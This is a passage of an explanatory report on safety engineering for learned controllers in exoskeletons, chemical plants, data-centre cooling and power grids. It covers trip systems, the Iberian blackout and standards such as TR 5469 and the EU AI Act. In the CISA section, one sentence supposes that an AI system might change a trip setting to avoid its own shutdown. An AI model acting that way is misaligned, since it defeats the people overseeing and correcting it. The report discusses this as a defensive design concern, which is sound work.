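| ISO 25785-2 | Installing and using these robots | Planned as a separate document |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including some used at home | Published in 2014 |

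ISO lists the first part as a committee draft under consultation. It still needs a wider round of comments and votes, then final approval. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard would appear around mid-2028, after Agility intends to have Digit 5 on general sale.

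Until then, manufacturers can apply general standards for the reliability of safety functions, as Agility is doing. These standards can set how often a shut-off may fail, but not how hard a push a humanoid should withstand or how it should fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents work on this gap by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. According to The Robot Report, the group of more than 60 people called for measures of stability, ways to test them, and standards for how robots respond to a fall. Without agreed tests, buyers can't easily compare manufacturers' claims.

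Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 would leave many uses of general-purpose robots uncovered. The draft excludes homes and places open to the public, as well as inherently dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. It also excludes wearable robots, so it would not apply to a self-balancing exoskeleton such as Atalante.

China may regulate humanoids more broadly. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards, according to 周 and 张 (2026), *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Two concern mechanical and electrical safety. Another, on ethical design, would require a robot to ask for the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and to have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. These ethical design rules address harms that can't be measured as force. The standards are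 still proposals and have not been fully written, and the public has until 9 December to comment.

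## Does the approach carry over to AI that runs infrastructure?

Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment, such as a data centre's cooling plant and a distillation column in a chemical works. Industry protected such plants with layers of safeguards long before it used AI to control them, and most of an exoskeleton's layers have a counterpart there.

| Exoskeleton | Industrial plant or power grid |
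|---|---|
| Limit on torque, speed or angle | Limit on pressure, temperature or voltage, or on how fast they change |
| Metal end stop | Relief valve that opens by itself at high pressure |
| Emergency stop or automatic cut-off | Trip system that shuts down or disconnects equipment |
| Override by the wearer or an attendant | Manual operation from a control room |
| Safety layer that checks commands | Local control system that checks settings before applying them |

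Limits for infrastructure are often easier to choose than limits for a person wearing an exoskeleton. A steel vessel has a rated pressure, and engineers know its strength far better than a clinician knows the strength of a patient's bones.

### A cut-off with its own sensors and valves

Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs at 8 bar in a vessel rated for 12. The ordinary control system holds the pressure steady by adjusting a feed valve. If the control system fails and the pressure reaches 10 bar, a separate safety instrumented system closes a second valve to stop the feed. If the pressure still climbs to 12 bar, a spring-loaded relief valve opens.

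The safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with a limit, and valves. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, they should be separate from the ordinary controls unless engineers can show that sharing a part does not weaken the protection. Typically, compressed air holds the shut-off valve open against a spring, and the safety system closes the valve by releasing the air. A broken wire or a loss of air therefore also closes the valve, just as a broken wire opens the contactor on the Levio exoskeleton.

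This is the closest industrial counterpart to an exoskeleton's independent cut-off, because it works whatever the controller commands and without anyone pressing a button. But restarting a chemical plant is expensive and can itself be dangerous, so engineers try to avoid false trips as well as missed ones, often by using several sensors with a voting rule. The table assumes that each sensor misses one dangerous pressure in 100, gives a false alarm once in ten years, and fails independently of the others.

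| Arrangement | Dangerous pressures missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | Very rare |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | Very rare |

With three sensors, one false alarm does not stop the plant, and the trip still works if one sensor is dead. The trip also depends on the valve closing. If the valve sticks once in 100 demands and the logic unit fails once in 10,000, the failure probabilities of the sensors, logic unit and valve add up to 0.0003 + 0.0001 + 0.01, or about one failure in 96 demands. That meets only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. A second valve in the same pipe would reduce the total to about one in 2,000, which is SIL 3, although a shared cause such as dirt in the pipe would make the real figure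 worse.

A learned controller can weaken this protection by triggering the safety system more often, even if the safety system itself is unchanged. If the system fails once in 2,000 demands and has to act once a year, it will fail dangerously about once in 2,000 years. An AI controller that saves energy by running close to the limit might trigger it every week, which would cut the interval to about 38 years. Plant owners therefore need to count how often the AI triggers the safety system and treat a rise as a warning, even if the system works every time.

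A trip system can also miss harm that builds up slowly. A waterworks controller might keep pressure and flow within their limits but add slightly too little disinfectant for a week. People could fall ill even though the controller exceeded no limit, so the waterworks also needs an independent check on water quality.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the companies let a new version control the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it works:

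1. Every five minutes, the AI system receives readings from thousands of sensors through the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards settings whose effects it is unsure about, and checks the rest against limits that the data centre's operators have written.
4. It sends the best settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

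If the AI breaks a safety limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also take the plant out of AI control at any time. Conventional on-site rules then take over smoothly, so the equipment does not change speed abruptly.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup takes over from a learned controller. The backup is easier to provide here than on a walking exoskeleton because the conventional rules could run the plant before the AI was installed. Conditions also change slowly enough for the AI to choose new settings only every five minutes.

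The second check runs on site, so it still works if the cloud system sends a bad command. But Gamble and Gao do not say whether it uses separate sensors, so one faulty thermometer might cause both checks to fail. A safety instrumented system would have its own thermometers.

Gamble and Gao report that the AI improved cooling efficiency by 12 per cent at launch and by about 30 per cent nine months later. Google had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Both figures are relative to the plants' historical performance, so other changes could account for part of the improvement. They also apply only to cooling. If cooling used a tenth of a data centre's electricity, a 30 per cent saving would reduce its total use by 3 per cent.

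Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. The industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of up to 40 per cent as its benchmark.

### What followed in buildings

The best public test of a similar system took place at two commercial facilities, a university campus and a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues had an AI controller and the existing rule-based controller run the cooling plant on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather and demand, they found energy savings of 9 and 13 per cent. These figures are lower than Google's but more convincing, because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. However, the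 tests avoided the height of summer, and the AI saved less on hot days.

The controller had to satisfy 59 limits on its commands and 24 limits on their results. A limit on commands works like a torque clip, because the software can reject a setting outside the permitted range. A limit on results, such as a future water temperature, is harder to enforce because the controller has to predict what the plant will do.

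The controller trains several neural networks to make these predictions and measures how much they disagree. Suppose they predict a water temperature of 7.0 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the limit is 7.5. With a safety margin of two standard deviations, the controller treats the temperature as 7.6 degrees and rejects the setting. The margin helps when the networks disagree, but because they learn from the same data, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

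This happened in a mild form during development. The existing rules had nearly always produced the same settings, so the networks could predict the plant's behaviour well without learning what the settings did. In some networks, the settings had almost no effect on the predictions. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, but Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

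The limits also caused trouble because facility managers had never had to write down every condition they cared about, and some of their limits contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permitted action. During the tests, the AI kept to the limits on results about as well as the existing rules did, but both sometimes broke them. Such violations may be acceptable when they affect only shoppers' comfort. If a violation could injure someone, the building would need a separate cut-off that measures the result instead of relying on a prediction.

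The controller also retrained every day, producing a new version that nobody had approved individually. It sometimes tried settings with less certain results to learn from them. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that learning on live equipment could lead to unsafe temperatures, so Meta trains its cooling controller in a simulator.

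It is less clear how widely such systems have spread. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists other installations, including telecommunications sites and a commercial building in northern Europe. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence for commercial cooling as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also questions whether Google's data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, without a public primary source to confirm it. The system relies on learned predictions either way, so the label matters little for safety.

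### Chemical plants and grids

AI has run part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for several years. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, describes a distillation column that makes an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The AI adjusts two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level. It first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. A revised version started that April and is now part of normal operation. Yokogawa reports that the AI cut steam use by 40 per cent.

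The plant's staff said they were not worried, because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to the normal control system. Even so, operators phoned a manager several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who needs permission may stop the AI too late, so the plant should let anyone on shift stop it without asking.

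Several AI agents now control acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) says it trained them in a simulator and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. Early results show 10 to 15 per cent less steam and chemical use and much less manual intervention. Yokogawa sells both systems, so it has reason to present them favourably, but both cases show that a plant can add a learned controller without replacing its safety system.

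On power grids, people mostly use AI for advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven results and outputs they cannot audit limit wider use. This may change, as the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

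### When a stop cuts off a service

A chemical plant can usually shut down without hurting its customers, but people may depend on infrastructure every minute. Switching off a power supply can stop the lifts in a tower block and the ventilator of a patient at home. The data centre cannot stop its cooling for long either. If its servers give off 1 megawatt of heat and the site stores 100 cubic metres of chilled water, the water warms by 6 degrees in about 42 minutes. The operators then have to restore the cooling or shut down the servers and whatever depends on them.

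The safe state is therefore often to keep running under simpler control, as with Google's on-site rules. Stopping the AI and stopping the service have to be separate actions, so that operators can remove a misbehaving controller without cutting off everyone who relies on the plant.

For some faults, though, equipment has to disconnect to avoid damage. A power station that stays connected when the voltage is too high could destroy its own electronics and be out of service for months. But if many power stations disconnect at the same time, the grid collapses.

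### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. The blackout shows how protective devices can bring down the system they belong to. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, and did not identify AI as a cause.

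On an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth without doing any useful work. Engineers call it reactive power and measure it in megavars. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output:

Q = P × tan(arccos pf)

- **Q** is the reactive power in megavars.
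- **P** is the plant's output in megawatts.
- **pf** is the power factor, a setting between 0 and 1.

At a power factor of 0.98, reactive power is about a fifth of real power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use this ratio to estimate the effect of the first event in the final minute and a half. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, so they absorbed about 100 megavars less. The voltage rose before anything had broken.

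ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the main steps that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
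| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and pushed other plants towards their own limits.

A simplified example shows how this can happen even if every relay protects its own plant as intended. Suppose three plants disconnect at 436, 438 and 440 kilovolts, and each one holds the voltage down by 3 kilovolts. A disturbance raises the voltage from 434 to 436.5. The first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 439.5, which disconnects the second. The voltage then rises to 442.5, which disconnects the third. A fast device that lowered the voltage by 3 kilovolts after the first plant disconnected would have kept the other two connected.

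In Spain, some relays did not work as they should have. The panel found that many protection settings did not match the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some plants disconnected at voltages below the required threshold, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* adds that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips. Some owners said they had no fault recordings, according to final report passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

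Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called for a review of the settings to prevent further "incorrect disconnections". It has an interest in emphasizing the generators' mistakes, but the panel's findings support it on this point. The panel also found weaknesses beyond the generators. Spain let the voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, but some plants only had to stay connected up to that level, so even correct settings would have left them little or no margin.

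The grid-wide emergency plan did not help either. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means generation is too low. POWER Magazine reports that the plan worked as designed in both countries. But the original problem was high voltage, and the plan made it worse because, as Albustami and Taha explain, disconnecting demand can raise the voltage further.

Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but someone had to decide to switch each one on. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors earlier, when the voltage was low. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and recommends automatic switching.

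It also recommends smoothing rapid changes in output. If the first 500 megawatts had disappeared over ten minutes instead of 48 seconds, operators would have had much more time to connect the reactors. Like a limit on how fast an exoskeleton's torque may change, this rule works whether a person, a market signal or an AI system causes the change.

Making the layers independent is therefore not enough when their actions affect each other. An exoskeleton could fail in a similar way. If one knee motor overheats and cuts out while the wearer is standing, the other knee must carry more weight and may exceed its own torque limit. An engineer who tests each knee separately would find that both cut-offs work, but not that one can trigger the other and cause a fall.

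Many copies of one AI controller could cause a chain reaction on a grid. Suppose 20,000 large buildings use the same cloud service to control their cooling, and each draws 50 kilowatts more when it falls back to its local rules. If the service fails, demand rises within minutes by 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each building is in its own safe state, but the grid may not be able to supply them all. The designer could stagger the fallbacks, as long as each building's local controls can keep it safe while it waits.

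### Who can still run the plant by hand?

Manual operation protects a plant only if its staff still know how to do it. At Yokkaichi, the older automatic controls never managed the two valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand. They may have to do so again if the AI fails, and the longer it has worked well, the more out of practice they will be.

Reliable AI makes the problem worse because operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose a plant has five shift teams and has to switch from the AI to manual control once every two years. Each team then takes over about once in ten years, possibly in the middle of an emergency, and some operators will never have done it before.

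A plant can keep its operators practised at running it without the AI by switching the AI off for one planned shift every month, though this uses some extra energy. The cooling experiment used the conventional rules every other day, which had the side effect of confirming that they still worked. Simulators are useful for practising responses to dangerous faults, but they can't reveal that a hand valve has rusted shut.

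The restoration after the Iberian blackout shows why real practice matters. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Equipment, communications and people all contributed to the failures. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years.

### What CISA and its partners advise

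On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that language models can invent plausible but false information.

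The agencies do not oppose all AI in industrial plants. They distinguish smaller predictive models, which already work close to the machinery, from language models, which companies typically use for business tasks. For AI that affects equipment, their main recommendations are:

- Provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and define in advance when to use it.
- Limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.
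- Send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI permanent access to the network.
- Train staff to run the plant without AI and to check its output with other sensors or their own senses.
- Record what the AI received and what it did.

Sending data in only one direction is the strongest of these measures. An AI system that receives readings but cannot send anything back cannot change a trip setting, whether through an error, an attack or an attempt to avoid its own shutdown, though it can still mislead the people who read its advice. A system that adjusts valves directly, like the one at Yokkaichi, has to send commands, so the plant must keep that connection separate from the safety system.

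Good records would also help after an accident, as the missing fault recordings in Spain show. An expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

Human involvement is a weaker safeguard. A person can usefully approve a maintenance plan, but CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Fast hazards need automatic limits, but these don't have to use AI. For example, a relay can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a fixed threshold.

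The boundary around safety decisions is also less clear than the warning about language models suggests. The same document lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the tasks for which some local controllers already use small predictive models. This could mean a model that only helps keep a process steady, or one that is part of a safety function. The advice is voluntary, so plant owners decide where to set that boundary unless a binding rule sets it.

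## Do current rules let a learned component carry a safety function?

The binding rules for exoskeletons and other machines mostly don't forbid a learned safety function. But a manufacturer has to show that the function is reliable enough, and standards bodies have not yet agreed on how to show this for a large neural network.

### What an exoskeleton has to meet

In the US, the FDA regulates exoskeletons that move paralysed or weakened legs for medical purposes. The maker of the ReWalk applied for approval in 2013, and a year later the agency put this type of device in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The FDA's *Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015) lists nine risks and the measures against them:

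| Risk | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Instability, falls and resulting injuries | Clinical and bench tests, software hazard analysis, training |
| Bruises, abrasions, pressure sores and other soft-tissue injuries | Clinical tests, training, labelling |
| Changes in blood pressure and heart rate | Clinical tests, training, labelling |
| Reaction of the skin or other tissue to the materials | Biocompatibility assessment |
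| Premature battery failure | Battery tests, labelling |
| Interference with other electrical equipment | Electromagnetic tests, labelling |
| Burns and electric shock | Electrical and thermal tests, labelling |
| Malfunction that causes unexpected movement or stopping | Clinical and bench tests, software hazard analysis, training |
| Use error | Clinical tests, training, labelling |

The FDA turned these measures into "special controls", which are legal requirements for this one type of device. They were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the federal rules. Anyone who wants to sell a new leg exoskeleton has to meet these controls and show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

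The special controls set no numerical limit on force or torque and no maximum failure rate. Manufacturers must test a manual override only "if present", so the rule does not require one. The list also doesn't mention fractures that happen without a fall, such as the broken heel bones in the trial by Gagnon and colleagues.

The FDA requires "appropriate" verification, validation and hazard analysis for software, and doesn't distinguish learned controllers from programmed ones. A neural network could therefore carry a safety function if the agency's reviewers accepted the evidence. The rule lets reviewers judge an unusual design on its merits, but manufacturers can't tell from it how much evidence will be enough.

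IEC 80601-2-78, the international standard for medical rehabilitation robots, is more specific about movement. Besides the misalignment, shared control and preset movement limits mentioned earlier, it covers hazards such as moving parts and sharp edges, according to Massardi and colleagues. A companion document from BSI, the British standards body, describes tests that manufacturers of powered walking exoskeletons can use to check conformity.

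ISO 13482 covers exoskeletons that are not medical devices, such as those used for lifting at work. In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The 2014 edition applies until the new one replaces it.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), gives wearable robots their own chapter. Its table of contents lists assistive forces, joint injuries from movement beyond the natural range, uncoordinated motion, and hazards when putting the device on or taking it off. The draft has separate clauses on safe design and added safeguards for most of these hazards, but only a clause on safe design for loss of power or shutdown. This makes sense for an exoskeleton, because a safeguard that needs electricity may fail along with the motors.

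The draft also has an annex on how reliable safety functions must be. It still excludes medical devices, so the same machine may fall under different standards depending on whether the manufacturer sells it to a clinic or a warehouse.

### How TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

Many of the reviews that safety standards prescribe compare a program with its specification, which leaves little to examine in a neural network. ISO and the IEC published *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (TR 5469, 2024) to try to close this gap. The report notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

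TR 5469 first classifies uses of AI by how they could affect a safety function. The table shows its six usage levels, with invented examples for an exoskeleton whose torque cut-off protects the knee.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make automatic decisions | A network decides when to cut the torque |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions | A network looks for signs of a worn torque sensor |
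| B1 | Helps to develop a function that makes automatic decisions | An AI tool writes part of the cut-off's program |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that does not | An AI tool writes part of a diagnostic program |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A gait controller changes how often the cut-off has to act |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer counts steps |

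The report then sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, which could include a simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand. For class II they are only partly sufficient, but engineers can make up the difference with other methods. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. A single product can contain more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may belong to class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to class II or III.

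Combining the level with the class shows what the developer has to do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and additional requirements | No suitable methods known |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

The AI may learn only during development at levels A1 to C, but it may keep learning in use at level D because its mistakes there can't affect the safety function.

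TR 5469 has developers work out the additional requirements for class II themselves. They define the properties they need, such as robustness to unusual inputs, and then choose methods and pass marks for the training data, the training and the finished network. The report also describes designs that make a network's errors less dangerous, including a non-learned backup, a "safety cage" that limits the output, and several networks that vote. The backup and the cage correspond to the Simplex architecture and the safety filters described earlier. The report warns that if the cage is too tight, the network ends up imitating it, and there is little point in having the network.

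The classification is useful because it separates what the AI does from how well anyone can check it, but its boundaries are debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships that refuel with hydrogen. If gas leaks, one learned model estimates the size of the leak and another predicts how the cloud will spread. The operators see the forecast with its margin of uncertainty and can act early. If the concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen can burn, a separate conventional system shuts down the refuelling.

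Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because the shutdown works without it. However, the forecast is meant to let operators keep the leak from triggering a shutdown. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect, a change in how often a safety system has to act, as an example of level C. A class III network would be acceptable at level D but not at level C.

TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Another part will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development.

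### What European law adds

A non-medical exoskeleton sold in the EU counts as a machine. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older directive on machines. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body has to assess it, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. When such a system is built into a larger machine, only the system needs this independent assessment.

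The regulation therefore allows learned safety functions if an outsider checks them. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether this condition covers networks that stop learning before sale, because their behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network needs no outside assessment, although it is about as hard to check as one that keeps learning. It would be safer to have the network assessed anyway.

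Some requirements apply even if the learned part has no safety function. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Hard limits are an obvious way to meet the first requirement. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) adds that a machine's network connections must not create hazards. If a manufacturer sends gait updates over the internet, for example, nobody should be able to use the same connection to raise the torque limit.

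The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system itself. Under the original text, AI in a product is "high-risk" if the AI is a safety component and the product needs outside assessment under laws such as those on machinery or medical devices. Safety components include any part whose failure endangers people, so an exoskeleton's gait controller could qualify even if a separate cut-off guards it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Where appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording suits an exoskeleton better than a simple duty to cut the power would.

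But the article does not set a maximum stopping time or require the button to have its own circuit. A button that only sends a stop request to the controller's software might satisfy the wording, so manufacturers still need the stricter rules for emergency stops on machinery.

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, according to the reference list of *ARC-2* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The adopted law may differ from that proposal, so manufacturers should check the final dates and scope in the Journal.

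### Should safety functions stay non-learned?

Some engineers would keep learning out of safety functions. They can point out that nobody can list a network's failures in advance, and that proving a low failure rate by testing can take millions of hours. A fixed torque limit avoids both problems. Keeping learning out was also the traditional approach. *AI at work* (2021) notes that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI offered only classic safety functions, such as light barriers, for safety-critical tasks.

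A light barrier stops a machine when something interrupts its beam. It works well at the entrance to a robot cell, but it can't tell a person from a pallet and it protects only a fixed boundary. A robot that relied on one while moving among people and goods would have to stop for everything or stay behind a fence. Those who would allow learned safety functions argue that only a trained network can reliably recognise some hazards, such as a person lying partly hidden on the floor, so banning the network would leave people less protected.

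The car industry has gone furthest in this direction. Its specification ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI to existing vehicle safety standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers should derive these requirements from sources such as the range of possible inputs, an analysis of how the AI could cause harm, and weaknesses found in use. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, announced its first certification under the specification, for a research centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, so it does not show that a particular network detects people reliably enough.

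Such evidence is hard to collect. TR 5469 recommends basing the size of a person detector's test on the required failure rate. Suppose a robot meets a person ten times an hour, and every miss counts as a dangerous failure. To stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the detector must miss fewer than one person in ten million encounters. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million encounters without a miss. The encounters must also be independent and typical of real use, so a thousand frames of the same worker would not count as a thousand encounters.

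If a separate, non-learned sensor catches 99 of every 100 people the network misses, the requirement falls to 300,000 encounters. That is still a large test, but a company with a fleet of robots could manage it. The two sides therefore disagree less about this combination than about a network alone.

Rules should probably allow learned detection as an addition to fixed protection. A network that slows a robot when it detects someone can prevent injuries that a simple sensor would not, and if it fails, the fixed limits still apply. TR 5469 leaves room for this at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A network that can switch off or loosen the fixed protection, as NVIDIA's camera system does for forklifts, needs much stronger evidence.

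This rule does not cover hazards that no simple sensor can detect, because there is then no fixed protection for a learned component to add to. The remaining options are to use a learned safety function, restrict how people use the machine, or not use it at all. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets different reliability requirements for different classes of robot. A similar distinction could help here, since a detector can be less reliable on a weak, light robot than on a strong one.

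### A learned gait with a fixed cut-off

Consider a leg exoskeleton for use with crutches. A neural network, frozen before sale, controls the gait. A separate circuit measures the torque at each knee and disconnects the motors above 40 newton metres, and the network has no means of changing that limit. The current rules would treat the two parts roughly as follows:

| Rule | Learned gait controller | Fixed torque cut-off |
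|---|---|---|
| FDA special controls (US medical device) | Software hazard analysis, bench and clinical tests | Bench tests of the safeguard |
| TR 5469 (guidance) | Level C or D | Contains no AI, so ordinary standards apply |
| EU Machinery Regulation (non-medical use) | Must keep the machine within its task and range of movement | No outside assessment on account of machine learning |
| EU AI Act, 2024 text (medical use) | Probably high-risk, because a failure could injure the wearer | Not an AI system |

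Under TR 5469, the network's level depends on whether its behaviour can weaken the cut-off. The network affects how often the cut-off has to act, which suggests level C. If the network also belonged to class III, TR 5469 would offer no accepted way to approve it.

The designer can make a reasonable case for level D, at least for random failures. Suppose the cut-off breaks 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, as in the earlier example. If each breakdown leads to at most one injury before someone repairs the device, the injury rate from excessive torque can't exceed 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if the network commands too much torque every minute.

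Design errors are harder to exclude. The circuit may take 20 milliseconds to react, so a network that produces many short spikes could hurt the knee without triggering the cut-off. The designer would have to test the cut-off with the worst commands the motors can carry out, not just with those the network normally produces.

If the network may also set the torque limit, for example by raising it to 60 newton metres when it recognises stairs, the network becomes part of the safety function, at level A1. In the EU, an independent body might have to assess it, depending on how the authorities interpret "self-evolving". A simple alternative is to fix the limit at 60 newton metres in the circuit, if the wearer's joints can tolerate that much torque, and let the network choose only lower values.

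A cut-off also doesn't keep the wearer balanced. If the same network had to keep a self-balancing exoskeleton upright, it would carry a safety function whatever the manufacturer called it, because a wrong command could cause a fall. The FDA requires a separate overhead safety system for the newer Atalante, so protection against falls doesn't rely on the controller, but a person walking alone at home has no such system.
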